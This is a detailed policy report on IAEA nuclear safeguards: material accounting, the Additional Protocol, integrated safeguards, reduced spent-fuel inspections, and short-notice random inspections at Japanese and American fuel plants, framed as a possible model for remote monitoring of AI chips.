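# Trading inspection frequency for broader information in IAEA safeguards, and whether hardware telemetry could do the same for AI

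## How nuclear safeguards work and what was exchanged

Nuclear safeguards are the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, verifies that States keep nuclear material in peaceful use. Most of these States have no nuclear weapons and belong to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which obliges them to accept this verification on all their nuclear material. Inspectors count and measure the material on site. Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals, cameras and the accounts each State submits.

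In 2001 the IAEA began to visit some States less often because they had given it more information about their nuclear industries and access to more places, and it had found no sign of hidden nuclear work there. For AI, researchers have proposed monitoring the location and activity of chips remotely, but it is unclear how many site visits this data could replace.

This report treats two questions separately: whether a State's declared material is in the location recorded in its accounts, and whether the State has anything it never declared.

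### What inspectors verify

A State without nuclear weapons accepts verification through a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The IAEA published the model text for these agreements, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (usually cited as INFCIRC/153), in 1972. Under such an agreement, the State accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, and the IAEA has the right and the duty to ensure that they are applied to all of it. The stated objective is the timely detection of any diversion of "significant quantities" of material, and deterrence through the risk of early detection.

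Accounting is the core of the system. The State divides its facilities into material balance areas, zones drawn so that the operator can measure whatever enters or leaves. It reports each change in the inventory to the IAEA within 30 days after the end of the month in which the change occurred. At intervals the operator also takes a physical inventory, which means measuring or estimating everything actually on hand. The comparison between books and stock gives a figure called material unaccounted for:

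material unaccounted for = (previous physical inventory + increases − decreases) − new physical inventory

If a plant starts with 500 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 300 and ships 280, its books should show 520. If the operator finds 518, 2 kilograms are unaccounted for. Someone may have taken them, or the instruments may be slightly off, so the IAEA has to give its result for each area with the limits of accuracy.

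Inspectors visit facilities to check whether these accounts are accurate. At a routine inspection, they compare the State's reports with the operator's records, make their own measurements, take samples and check the instruments. Container seals and storage-hall cameras show whether anyone has opened or moved something since the last visit, so inspectors do not have to measure everything again. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) lists nearly 3,000 field verifications, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals for 2025.

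In a routine inspection, inspectors have access only to the records and to "strategic points" that the State and the IAEA have agreed on in advance, so even a thorough inspection provides evidence mostly about declared material. The IAEA can call for a special inspection elsewhere, but it must first consult the State, and a disagreement goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors, its main decision-making body, or to arbitration.

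### How the IAEA derived the visiting schedule

From the late 1980s the IAEA followed the Safeguards Criteria, a checklist of what inspectors should do at each type of facility and how often. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) explains how the agency's staff derived the checklist. They traced the ways a State could divert material from each type of facility, then estimated how long the State would need to turn that material into a form usable in a weapon. They assumed that any State might be able to do this processing, because they could not rule it out.

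The unit of concern is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the IAEA cannot exclude that a State could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium the IAEA uses 8 kilograms. The timeliness goal is the longest time that should pass before the IAEA detects the abrupt diversion of one significant quantity or more:

| Kind of material | Examples | Timeliness goal |
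|---|---|---|
| Unirradiated direct-use | separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium | one month |
| Irradiated direct-use | spent reactor fuel | three months |
| Indirect-use | depleted, natural and low-enriched uranium | one year |

Inspection intervals are longer for materials that need more work before a State could use them in a weapon. Separated plutonium is close to weapon form. The plutonium in spent fuel is still mixed with intensely radioactive waste products, and a State has to extract it chemically in a reprocessing plant. Low-enriched uranium needs either further enrichment or time in a reactor followed by reprocessing.

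These goals determine how often inspectors visit. How much they check on each visit depends on a detection probability, the chance that inspectors will detect the diversion of a given amount of material. The Criteria use three levels, 20, 50 and 90 per cent, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection, with higher levels for direct-use material. Higher levels require much more work. If a State has emptied ten of the 100 containers in a store, and measuring a container always exposes an empty one, inspectors who pick at random need to measure three containers for at least a 20 per cent chance of finding an empty one, seven for 50 per cent and twenty for 90 per cent.

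The IAEA later noted that the checklist specified activities but not their objectives, so inspectors concentrated on completing the list. The checklist also took little account of the State where a facility was located. Inspectors treated a reactor of a given type much the same whether the country had a large nuclear industry or no other nuclear facilities.

### Iraq and the gap in the system

For many years the IAEA looked mainly at what States had declared, although its agreements already covered all nuclear material. The weakness of this approach became clear in the early 1990s, when it emerged that Iraq had run a clandestine nuclear weapons programme that the IAEA had failed to detect. In *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), the IAEA says this failure led it to look at a State as a whole. More frequent inspections of declared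 sites would have been a poor remedy, since counting declared fuel every month reveals little about an undeclared building.

Between 1991 and 1993 the Board of Governors reaffirmed the IAEA's right to ensure that all nuclear material in a State's peaceful activities was under safeguards. It also asked the IAEA to verify the correctness and completeness of States' declarations, that is, whether the declared items were accurate and whether anything was missing.

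At the end of 1993 the IAEA started a development programme called Programme 93+2. IAEA staff sorted the possible new measures by legal basis. Existing agreements already allowed some, including environmental sampling, which can detect traces of nuclear work, and the use of satellite images. In June 1995 the Board took note of the plan to apply these. Other measures seemed to need new legal authority, so a committee of the Board negotiated the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997. Its principal aim, according to an IAEA brochure, is assurance about "both declared and possible undeclared activities". A State is bound only once it has accepted a protocol of its own.

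### What the Additional Protocol makes a State declare and open

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints the model text in its briefing book on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A State that accepts it must declare:

- research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle that involves no nuclear material, and where it takes place;
- every building on a nuclear site, with its use and a map;
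- the scale of work at places that make certain equipment, such as rotor tubes for enrichment centrifuges, or that build hot cells, the shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material;
- uranium mines, and plants that concentrate uranium or thorium ore;
- stocks of less refined uranium above ten tonnes at one location, or thorium above twenty, and larger exports and imports of such material for non-nuclear use;
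- material that the IAEA has exempted from safeguards, and the location or further processing of certain wastes that contain plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233;
- exports of specified equipment and non-nuclear material;
- plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years.

Much of this information never appears in a material balance. It describes the workshops, raw uranium, specialists and imported parts that a hidden programme would need. The State sends most of the declaration within 180 days, updates it by 15 May each year and reports exports every quarter.

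The Protocol also provides for complementary access, under which inspectors may go to any place on a nuclear site, to declared mines and to decommissioned facilities. They may visit declared research and manufacturing locations to resolve a question or an inconsistency, and they may ask to take environmental samples at any other location they specify. The IAEA must normally give 24 hours' notice, but two hours is enough when inspectors are already on the site for another inspection, and in exceptional cases the notice can be shorter still.

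The IAEA may not check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so it has to choose which visits to make. A State can ask for managed access, which protects commercial secrets or sensitive designs as long as the IAEA can still do what it needs to rule out undeclared activity. Away from nuclear sites, a State that cannot admit inspectors to a workshop or sampling location must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means. Another article, which matters for remote monitoring, requires the State to permit and protect the transmission of data from IAEA cameras and measuring devices, including unattended ones.

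The IAEA later built on the Protocol by adopting the practice of reducing routine inspections, but none of the Protocol's articles promises this reduction.

### From declarations to the broader conclusion

For each State, a group of IAEA staff continually checks whether the State's declarations and other reports, the inspectors' findings, and open sources such as scientific articles and satellite images are consistent with one another. This process is called a State evaluation. The IAEA may query a State if, for example, a satellite image shows structures that are missing from the State's site map, or a published paper describes research with nuclear material that the State's inventory reports omit. The group reports to an internal committee, which advises the Director General, who reports the findings for all States to the Board each year.

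For a State with only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA concludes at most that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. It can draw the broader conclusion that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities if the State also has an Additional Protocol in force and the IAEA finds no indication of diversion or of undeclared material or activities. The IAEA counted 137 States with both instruments in force in 2024 and drew the broader conclusion for 75 of them. For 2025 the number was again 75, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), while the evaluation was still under way for 63 others.

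The phrase "all nuclear material" sounds stronger than the evidence behind it. The IAEA reports that it carried out enough checks, followed up the anomalies and found no indication of a problem. This does not prove that nothing undeclared exists, and the IAEA writes that absolute assurance is impossible. The value of "no indication" depends on where the IAEA was able to look and how likely it was to notice something. Before 1991 it had no indication of Iraq's programme either, because it was looking mainly at declared places. The Additional Protocol makes detection more likely by widening the search, but the IAEA gives no detection probability for undeclared activity, although it does for diversion from a declared store.

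A State must also earn the conclusion again each year. Japan has received it every year since 2004, according to the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna's statement on the safeguards report for 2025. Ukraine has lost it, which the European Union attributes to conditions outside Ukraine's control that keep inspectors from verifying some previously declared material. The EU adds that the IAEA found no indications of a proliferation concern there. A State can thus lose the broader conclusion without being suspected of cheating, because the IAEA can no longer verify enough.

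### Integrated safeguards

Between 1999 and 2001 the IAEA worked out how the broader conclusion should change its inspections. It presented the result to the Board in February 2002 as the conceptual framework for integrated safeguards. The term means the best combination of all the measures available under the two instruments, and only States with the broader conclusion qualify. The IAEA had put the first integrated safeguards approach into effect in 2001, and by 2014 it was applying such approaches in 53 States.

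The IAEA wrote a model approach for each type of facility and adapted it to the State. The model approaches included some reductions in the frequency and intensity of checks compared with the Safeguards Criteria. The IAEA also planned a general level of complementary access to look for undeclared activity. The Criteria remained the main basis for work at declared facilities, so the IAEA was only adjusting the old schedule.

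Information about *undeclared* activity can justify fewer checks on *declared* material because the timeliness goals assume that a State may have hidden facilities. The three-month goal for spent fuel makes sense if the State might have a hidden reprocessing plant ready to extract the plutonium. If a wide search finds no sign of such a plant, the State would probably have to build one before it could use the fuel for a weapon, so the IAEA can accept a longer gap between visits. The argument is much weaker for separated plutonium, which needs little further processing. This trade also makes the checks on declared material depend on the search for undeclared activity, because if the search misses a hidden plant, the IAEA will also have cut back the visits that might have caught the diversion of fuel to it.

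### Planning for the State as a whole

In its report for 2004, the IAEA introduced the term "state-level concept" for safeguards planned around a State as a whole. The plan for a single State, called a state-level approach, is an internal document that sets out the objectives for that State and the measures for meeting them. The IAEA carries out the plan through a yearly schedule. The early approaches under integrated safeguards relied on the Criteria. In 2013 and 2014, the IAEA proposed to revise those approaches, and eventually to write approaches for all other States, by starting from objectives.

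For States with comprehensive agreements the objectives come from acquisition path analysis. IAEA staff set out every technically plausible way in which the State could obtain material for a weapon, break each path into steps and define what they would need to detect at each step. They make no judgement about whether the State intends to follow any of the paths. The IAEA illustrates the method with a State that has declared a uranium conversion plant, which changes the chemical form of uranium, and a research reactor. One path to plutonium would run as follows:

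| Step | Where it happens | What the IAEA tries to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Divert uranium from the conversion plant | declared facility | diversion of declared material |
| Make the uranium into targets for irradiation | undeclared facility | undeclared manufacture |
| Irradiate the targets so that plutonium forms in them | declared reactor | misuse of a declared facility |
| Reprocess the targets to separate the plutonium | undeclared facility | undeclared reprocessing |

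Inspections at the conversion plant and the reactor can help detect the diversion and the irradiation, respectively. To detect target manufacture and reprocessing, the IAEA needs other measures, such as complementary access, environmental samples from research institutes and reviews of the State's scientific publications. Because the State must complete every step, detecting one can expose the whole path, so planners have some choice of which steps and measures to focus on. Where possible, they list more than one measure for each objective and compare the costs. They prioritize steps that involve material close to weapon use, that several paths share or that the State is technically able to take.

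Six State-specific factors then shape the plan:

- the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion that the IAEA has drawn for the State;
- the State's nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities;
- the technical capabilities of the national or regional authority that keeps the nuclear accounts;
- whether the IAEA can use certain measures there, such as remote monitoring or unannounced inspections;
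- the nature and scope of the State's cooperation, for instance how promptly it reports and admits inspectors;
- the IAEA's own experience in the State, including unresolved anomalies and practical obstacles such as power cuts.

Several of these directly affect the number of visits. The IAEA may do less checking on site if a State lets its operators attach IAEA electronic seals to shipments, and it will use another measure if a State cannot support remote monitoring. The IAEA describes all six as objective and technical, but that did not satisfy every government.

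### The legal room for fewer visits

The IAEA could reduce its inspections without a new treaty because INFCIRC/153 had allowed for this from the start. Under paragraph 6, the IAEA must take full account of new safeguards technology and make every effort to be cost-effective, through means such as random sampling and concentrating on material from which a State could readily make weapons, while minimizing effort on the rest. Paragraph 78 also requires the IAEA to keep the number, intensity, duration and timing of routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards.

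Paragraph 81 lists criteria for setting the actual level of inspection, including the form of the material, the quality of the State's accounting system, the character of its fuel cycle, its nuclear ties with other States and technical developments in safeguards. The absence of undeclared activity is not listed, but the list is open-ended, so the IAEA could take the broader conclusion into account without amending the agreement.

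Paragraph 80 of INFCIRC/153 does set a ceiling on yearly inspection effort in each State. The unit of effort is the person-day, which is one inspector having access to a facility on one day for at most eight hours, and 300 person-days make a person-year. Each reactor or sealed store adds 50 person-days a year to the State's maximum. For larger plants, the amount added depends on E, the inventory or yearly throughput in "effective kilograms", a unit that weights uranium by the square of its enrichment and counts plutonium at its full weight. A plant that handles plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, adds 30 × √E person-days, with a minimum of 450. Other plants add 100 + 0.4 × √E person-days.

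A plant that processes 400 kilograms of plutonium a year therefore has a ceiling of 600 person-days. A fuel plant that processes 250 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4 per cent also handles 400 effective kilograms, but its ceiling is 108 person-days.

The IAEA observed in 2014 that, for some types of facility, the ceiling on inspection effort is often much higher than the effort it needs. The agreement sets no minimum number of visits. Integrated safeguards do not change either side's legal rights, so if a State loses the broader conclusion, the IAEA can increase its routine inspections again within the limits already agreed with the State.

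## Fewer visits to spent fuel at power reactors

Light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, produce most of the world's nuclear electricity. The checks on their spent fuel are the clearest example of the IAEA trading visits for information. Under the Safeguards Criteria, the IAEA aimed to detect any diversion of this fuel within three months, so inspectors visited each reactor about four times a year. For States under integrated safeguards, the IAEA extended the goal to one year and dropped the quarterly visits. The fuel was still as useful for a weapon, but the IAEA now thought it unlikely that a State could prepare to extract the plutonium without anyone noticing.

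The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Nuclear Safeguards* lists Australia, Bulgaria, Hungary, Indonesia, Japan, Norway, Peru and Uzbekistan as the first eight States under integrated safeguards. In each, the IAEA cut routine scheduled inspections at some types of facility, such as light-water reactors. Only Bulgaria, Hungary and Japan had power reactors at the time, and Japan had by far the most. The longer goal is still available only to States with the broader conclusion, and many of these have no power reactors.

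### Why inspectors came every three months

Light-water reactor fuel comes in assemblies, which are long bundles of metal tubes filled with uranium pellets. While an assembly is in the reactor, some of its uranium turns into plutonium. *A Fresh Examination of the Proliferation Dangers of Light Water Reactors* (Gilinsky, Miller and Hubbard, 2004) estimates that one fully used assembly contains about five kilograms of plutonium. Two assemblies therefore hold more than the eight kilograms the IAEA treats as a significant quantity.

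Spent fuel assemblies are easier to track than powders or liquids. They are large and intensely radioactive, and the operator moves them with cranes and stores them under water. Inspectors can count them, measure their radiation and check seals and camera recordings for signs that someone has moved one. A State could defeat a simple count by replacing a missing assembly with a dummy or borrowing a real one from another reactor during the inspection. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists both methods.

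The three-month goal is based on an estimate of conversion time, the time a State would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a weapon. For plutonium in spent fuel, the IAEA estimates one to three months. This assumes the State already has every plant it needs, has tested the processes and has finished the other parts of the weapon. It excludes the time to transport the fuel and assemble the device.

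According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group of safeguards experts proposed the numbers for these goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. James Larrimore, who was technical secretary of the project that wrote the Safeguards Criteria, recalls that the IAEA kept them for 40 years with a single modification, the one for spent fuel under integrated safeguards.

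### The argument for a one-year goal

A State cannot use spent fuel in a weapon until it has reprocessed it. Larrimore explains in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective* that the IAEA chose the longer goal because it assumed it would probably notice a State secretly preparing to reprocess. An earlier edition of the IAEA's glossary, which Cochran quotes, contained the general rule that the IAEA could use longer goals in a State where it had "drawn and maintained" a conclusion that there was no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

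The time needed to build a reprocessing plant is also, on its own, a weak argument for yearly inspections. Even if construction takes about a year, a sensible State would finish the plant before taking any fuel, then divert the fuel just after an inspection. It would then need only the one to three months of conversion time, so the next yearly inspection would come many months too late. A long construction period helps the IAEA only by giving it more time to notice the plant.

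Both versions therefore depend on how well the IAEA can search for undeclared reprocessing with tools such as environmental samples, satellite images and complementary access. Ordinary inspections also contribute, because the reprocessing need not take place in a secret building. The IAEA illustrated this in 2014 with a path that starts at a declared power reactor and passes through a declared research facility:

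| Step | What the IAEA would use to detect it |
|---|---|
| Divert spent fuel assemblies from declared reactors | material accounting and inspections |
| Reprocess them in the hot cell of a declared research reactor | inspections and checks that the facility still matches its declared design |
| Convert the plutonium to metal at an undeclared place | open sources and, where it applies, complementary access |

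In a State with such hot cells, the IAEA can therefore visit the power reactors less often only if it also watches the research reactor.

A State with a declared reprocessing plant is a harder case because it can already separate plutonium from spent fuel. Cochran, a nuclear scientist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the conversion time for spent fuel in such a State should be one to three weeks, the same as for separated plutonium compounds. Cochran's example was Japan, which was also one of the first States under integrated safeguards. To justify fewer visits to Japan's reactors, the IAEA therefore has to find no hidden reprocessing plant and also be confident in its checks at the declared one.

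### What replaced the quarterly visits

The IAEA kept a yearly check of the whole inventory. Inspectors usually time it for a refuelling, when the reactor is open and they can verify the fuel in the core as well as in the storage pool. Between these checks, the IAEA makes a small number of random inspections at short notice or with no notice. By the end of 2013, it had short-notice schemes at 46 facilities in 13 States and arrangements for unannounced inspections at 50 facilities in 23 States. These figures cover all kinds of facility, not only reactors.

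An illustration with invented numbers shows the scale of the saving. A State has ten reactors. Under the old schedule, each receives one yearly inventory check and three shorter visits:

10 × 4 = 40 visits a year

Under the new schedule, each reactor still has its yearly check, plus a 20 per cent chance of one random visit:

10 × 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 12 visits a year on average

The number of visits falls by 70 per cent, but working time falls by less because a full inventory check usually takes longer than an interim visit. If the yearly inventory check takes three person-days of inspection and each interim visit takes one, the total falls by a little under half, from 60 person-days to 32.

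Random visits have an advantage over a fixed calendar because the State can never be sure that inspectors won't come. Under a quarterly schedule, it knows after each visit that it has nearly three months before the next. Random visits work best where inspectors can compare their findings with records that the operator filed beforehand and cannot change, which the IAEA calls mailbox declarations. But if only one reactor in five receives a random visit in a given year, the State still has good odds of avoiding one at any particular reactor.

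### How good the search has to be

The size of the gap left by the dropped visits can be worked out with a simple model. Suppose that a State has to divert fuel from a reactor and then reprocess it in a hidden plant, and that the IAEA can stop the attempt if it detects either step in time. If the two chances of detection are independent, then:

chance of missing the whole path = (1 − chance of timely detection at the reactor) × (1 − chance of finding the hidden plant in time)

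Assume that quarterly visits gave a 90 per cent chance of timely detection at the reactor, and give the IAEA no credit for any search for hidden plants before the change. The chance of missing the whole path was then 10 per cent. Now let timely detection at the reactor fall to 20 per cent. To keep the overall chance of a miss at 10 per cent, the search may miss the hidden plant only one time in eight:

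0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1

The search therefore has to succeed 87.5 per cent of the time. The requirement changes as follows with the chance of detection at the reactor:

| Timely detection at the reactor | Required success of the search |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 20% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 89.5% |
| 0% | 90% |

Once detection at the reactor falls to 50 per cent, most of the burden of detection has moved to the search. Further cuts in visits then make little difference to what the search must achieve.

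The 20 per cent figure is probably too high for the ten-reactor example. If random visits are equally likely at any time of year, a given reactor has a 5 per cent chance of receiving one in a particular three-month period. A State that diverts fuel just after the yearly check and needs three months to process it would therefore face a 5 per cent chance of being caught by a random visit, even if every visit were certain to expose the missing fuel. The random visits would then reduce what the search has to achieve by only half a percentage point.

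Leaving out any earlier search makes the task look easier than it was. Before integrated safeguards, the IAEA was already using some of its tools for finding hidden plants, including environmental sampling and satellite images. Suppose these tools gave a 50 per cent chance of finding a hidden plant, and detection at the reactor was 90 per cent. The overall chance of a miss was then 5 per cent. If detection at the reactor fell to 20 per cent, the search would need about a 94 per cent chance of finding the plant to keep the overall chance of a miss at 5 per cent. Whatever the search's starting point, the same fall in detection at the reactor means that the search has to become eight times less likely to miss.

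The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because a State that is good at hiding a plant may also be good at deceiving inspectors at a reactor. In the extreme case, every State that escaped the search would also escape the reactor checks, so the checks would add nothing. A search with an 87.5 per cent chance of success would then leave a 12.5 per cent chance of missing the whole path.

The model leaves out an important benefit of the yearly check, which is likely to reveal that fuel is missing even if it comes too late to stop the State from separating plutonium. A State that wants to keep its programme secret for years would have to fool every yearly check, for instance with convincing dummy assemblies. The path is more attractive to a State that would accept exposure within a year if it had the plutonium by then.

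### Whether the IAEA has published a figure

The IAEA does not appear to have published any estimate of how likely it is to find hidden reprocessing. It can calculate detection probabilities for declared material because inspectors know how many items should be in a store. Nobody can calculate what share of hidden reprocessing plants the IAEA finds, because the total number is unknown and a record of past discoveries would omit the plants it missed.

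The IAEA calls the kind of number required a "performance target", which its 2022 glossary defines as the degree to which a State's safeguards plan should meet a technical objective. The glossary's example is a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a certain period. A target for hidden reprocessing could have the same form, but the IAEA would still need evidence that its search could meet the target.

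Former insiders have pressed for such targets. Cooley, who once headed safeguards planning at the IAEA, wrote *IAEA Safeguards System* with Bytchkov. The paper calls the IAEA's progress with State-level planning "laudable and encouraging", but says the agency still needs to set performance targets before anyone can evaluate how well the plans work. Even the State concerned cannot read its plan, and no one outside the IAEA has assessed how effective the plans are.

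Bytchkov and Cooley also raise the concern that two groups of IAEA staff could evaluate similar States and disagree about how urgent it is to check their spent fuel. The IAEA counts a path as technically plausible if it could give the State a significant quantity of weapons-usable material within five years. For a State without reprocessing, the length of the path depends on how long the State would need to develop reprocessing, and the IAEA leaves that estimate to the group evaluating the State.

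The paper is a chapter of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Future of IAEA Safeguards* (2020), which resulted from a dialogue between Russian and American experts. Participants wanted measurable targets for how often and how intensively the IAEA should verify, and a good description of the targets for detecting undeclared material and activities. The IAEA had announced a project in July 2019 to define its targets better and standardize how staff assess a State's main fuel-cycle capabilities.

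Larrimore had raised a more basic problem when the IAEA was moving to State-level planning. The old system had a rule for how often to check declared material, but none for how often to look for undeclared activity. Larrimore asked on what basis the IAEA could decide how often to review satellite images, samples and other evidence, and whether it had a legal basis for setting such goals that governments would support. Timing matters for spent fuel because if the IAEA reviews an image of a new building a year after the image was taken, the State may already have finished reprocessing the fuel.

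### The dispute over the longer goal

Some of the sharpest criticism came from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a research group in Washington. In the preface to the study by Gilinsky and colleagues, its director, Henry Sokolski, argued that a one-year interval is safe only if the IAEA can tell in advance which States have no covert enrichment or reprocessing plants, and can detect the construction of new ones in time. He thought neither assumption was warranted. Inspectors had missed the enrichment programmes of Iraq, North Korea and Libya, and the world had learned of laboratory-scale work in South Korea and Taiwan only years later.

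The study argued that a reprocessing plant for a weapons programme could be much smaller and simpler than a commercial one. It cited a 1977 design exercise at an American national laboratory, which concluded that an experienced team could build such a plant in months. Reviewers disagreed widely about the schedule. The US government's auditors considered it "not highly probable" but credible in some circumstances. If the auditors were right, the IAEA might have one yearly cycle or less to notice the construction.

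Sokolski (2008), in *Falling Behind*, went further and wrote that relying heavily on integrated safeguards "may be unsound in principle". He reported that the IAEA's safeguards staff had admitted they could not yet be relied on to find covert fuel-making plants in the hardest cases, such as Iran.

Sokolski also pointed out that camera failures could go unnoticed for longer if inspectors visited less often. At many sites, inspectors collected the camera recordings on their visits every 90 days. Over six years, the IAEA had learned of 12 camera blackouts of more than 30 hours each, and only when inspectors arrived and downloaded the recordings. With yearly visits, a blackout could go unnoticed for up to 12 months. Sokolski supported having the cameras send their data to the IAEA continuously. The IAEA can then discover a failed camera without waiting for the next visit, although someone may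 still have to go to the site to find out what happened in the meantime.

Cochran, by contrast, argued that the goals had been too loose even before the extension. Cochran accepted the IAEA's conversion time of one to three months for spent fuel, but wanted the detection goal set at the lower end, one month. In the ten-reactor example, monthly visits would total 120 a year, three times the old schedule and ten times the new one.

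This criticism also leads to the best defense of the longer goal. If a State with a finished plant could reprocess the fuel in a month, quarterly visits would often have been too late as well, so the old schedule did not reliably offer the protection that critics want to restore. To catch such a State at the reactor, the IAEA would have to visit every few weeks or watch continuously. Finding the plant before it is ready is more useful, and for that the IAEA needs the information and access it gets under the Additional Protocol. The IAEA could also notice a hidden plant at several stages, from the purchase of equipment to construction and the release of radioactive gases during reprocessing. A wider search also covers paths that bypass the power reactors, such as enriching uranium from undeclared ore, which inspectors could not detect by visiting the fuel pool a fourth time each year.

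The failures on Sokolski's list are also weaker evidence against integrated safeguards than they appear. Iraq, North Korea and Libya had no Additional Protocol in force when they hid their programmes, so the IAEA would not have reduced its visits there on the basis of a broader conclusion. The cases show how badly the older system searched for undeclared plants, but they are less useful for judging the newer one. Most of them also involved enrichment, which is harder to detect from a distance than reprocessing.

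Among the critics, Gilinsky and colleagues recommended more inspections of light-water reactors in "countries of concern" and accepted that the IAEA had to concentrate its limited resources where they mattered most. They hoped for an objective way to define such countries. Integrated safeguards follow a similar principle, since the IAEA reduces visits only where it has drawn the broader conclusion. The main disagreement is about whether that conclusion is reliable enough to sort States this way, because a State that successfully hides a plant would also receive it.

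The replies make it plausible that the IAEA is better at finding hidden reprocessing than it was in 1990, but not that it succeeds 87.5 per cent of the time, or that its chance of a miss has fallen by a factor of eight. The one-year goal is therefore a reasonable judgement about where inspectors are most useful, but the IAEA has not shown that it detects the diversion and reprocessing of spent fuel as reliably as before. The risk is easiest to accept in a State with no declared reprocessing or large hot cells, where a hidden programme would have to start from nothing. It is greatest in a State that already has the skills and much of the equipment, because inspectors there would have the least time and the fewest signs for finding a hidden programme.

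## Random short-notice visits to fuel plants in Japan

Japan was the first country with a large nuclear industry to come under integrated safeguards. The IAEA applied them to its power reactors in September 2004 and to its uranium fuel plants in January 2005, according to Nagatani, Asano and colleagues in *Integrated Safeguards for the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility (PFPF)*. At the reactors, the IAEA saved visits by extending the timeliness goal for spent fuel. At the fuel plants, the goal for low-enriched uranium was already one year, so the IAEA needed another way to save visits. The operators gave the IAEA daily information about their work, and inspectors came on random days at short notice.

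### How the scheme works

A fuel plant receives uranium as a gas in large cylinders, converts it to powder, presses the powder into pellets and builds these into fuel assemblies. *転換施設および燃料加工施設を対象とする保障措置* (2006), an article in the Japanese nuclear encyclopedia ATOMICA, explains that such plants are hard to check because hundreds of tonnes of uranium may be in loose form and workers can reach it at almost every stage. Seals and cameras are of limited use in the process areas, so inspectors rely mainly on accurate accounts.

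Once a year, inspectors verify the whole inventory. They also have to check the uranium that enters and leaves during the rest of the year, and for this Japan's plants received an average of five random inspections a year, with a maximum of seven. An inspection works as follows:

1. Every day, the operator files its inventory changes in a "mailbox", originally on a floppy disk. The IAEA requires mailbox declarations to be electronic, time-stamped and irretrievable, so the operator cannot revise them later.
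2. The IAEA chooses the inspection days at random. It can notify the plant only between 9:30 and 10:00 in the morning. If it has not called by ten, there will be no random inspection that day.
3. The IAEA also tells the Japanese government, two hours before the inspection. As ATOMICA's *短時間通告ランダム査察* (2007) describes, national inspectors then have to leave for the plant immediately.
4. The inspectors use the mailbox to work out what should be on site and compare this with what they find.
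5. They pick some items at random and measure them.

An inspection is "unannounced" if inspectors simply appear at the gate, and "short-notice" if the IAEA calls a few hours ahead, as in Japan.

The scheme also reduced visits to reactors. The IAEA had been inspecting reactors to make sure that a State was not hiding a shortage of fresh fuel there by borrowing assemblies from a fuel plant. Once it was satisfied that the random inspections worked, it dropped those reactor inspections from 2003, a year before Japan received the broader conclusion. The IAEA was trading visits for better information about declared material, and it did not need a finding about undeclared activity.

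### Why a few random visits can cover more

Suppose a plant finishes four assemblies a day, 360 days a year, and keeps each one for ten days before shipping it. It makes 1,440 assemblies a year and has 40 in its store at any time. Inspectors making one announced visit a month would find 480 of them in the store over the year. The operator knows the dates, so it knows which 960 assemblies will never be in the store during a visit. It could leave uranium out of any of these and record a full load, and the monthly visits would not detect it.

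Five random visits would find at most 200 assemblies, but the operator cannot know which ones. If it falsifies one assembly a month, there is a false one in the store on 120 of the 360 days. The chance that at least one visit falls on such a day is:

1 − (2/3)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 87 per cent

An operator could reduce this risk by falsifying all 12 assemblies within three days. False assemblies would then be in the store on only 12 days of the year, and the chance would fall to 16 per cent.

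Inspectors must also happen to pick a false assembly from the 40 in the store. If they measure five on each visit, and a measurement always exposes a false one, their chance of catching the operator is about 19 per cent if it spreads the fakes over the year and 12 per cent if it makes them together. With the twelve announced visits, they would have no chance. Random inspections therefore cover the whole year's production, but the five visits in this example fall well short of the 50 per cent detection probability that the IAEA aims for with low-enriched uranium.

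Inspectors can draw conclusions about the whole year from a few assemblies only if three conditions hold. Fishbone, Moussalli and colleagues (1994), in *Field Test of Short-Notice Random Inspections*, set them out:

- Every item must be available for selection, so the operator has to keep it on site long enough for a visit to be possible.
- The operator must declare what an item contains before it knows which items inspectors will choose.
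- The operator must not alter an item between its selection and its measurement.

The mailbox meets the second condition. Without it, an operator could wait until inspectors arrived and then write records to match whatever was in the store.

### The trial at an American plant

The IAEA tested the method in 1993 at a Westinghouse fuel plant in South Carolina, where inspectors made eight unannounced visits between March and August. According to a later account, *Field test of short-notice random inspections*, they usually came straight from Canada, where the IAEA has a regional office.

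The mailbox was a desktop computer in a sealed metal box, with its keyboard locked inside and an opening for the disk drive. Over six months, Westinghouse staff used it to file about 2,700 transactions involving some 1,000 assemblies. They filed most entries the next day, or after the weekend. Only about ten assemblies were declared and packed for shipment on the same day, which would have left inspectors no time to check them.

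The plant had more trouble keeping assemblies available. Westinghouse was supposed to hold each one for seven days, and later for four, but could not always do so without disrupting its work. About 40 per cent of the assemblies stayed seven days or less before packing, and about 20 per cent stayed four days or less. A random visit was less likely to cover an assembly that left early.

The visits also took up staff time. Each inspection lasted two or three days. The plant needed an hour and a quarter on average to produce its inventory lists, and inspectors needed about three hours from arrival to identify the assemblies they wanted to measure. Staff escorted the inspectors to the storage areas and helped explain mismatches between the mailbox, the lists and the actual stock. Some mismatches came from errors in the data, others from limitations in the IAEA's software or because the plant kept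 running.

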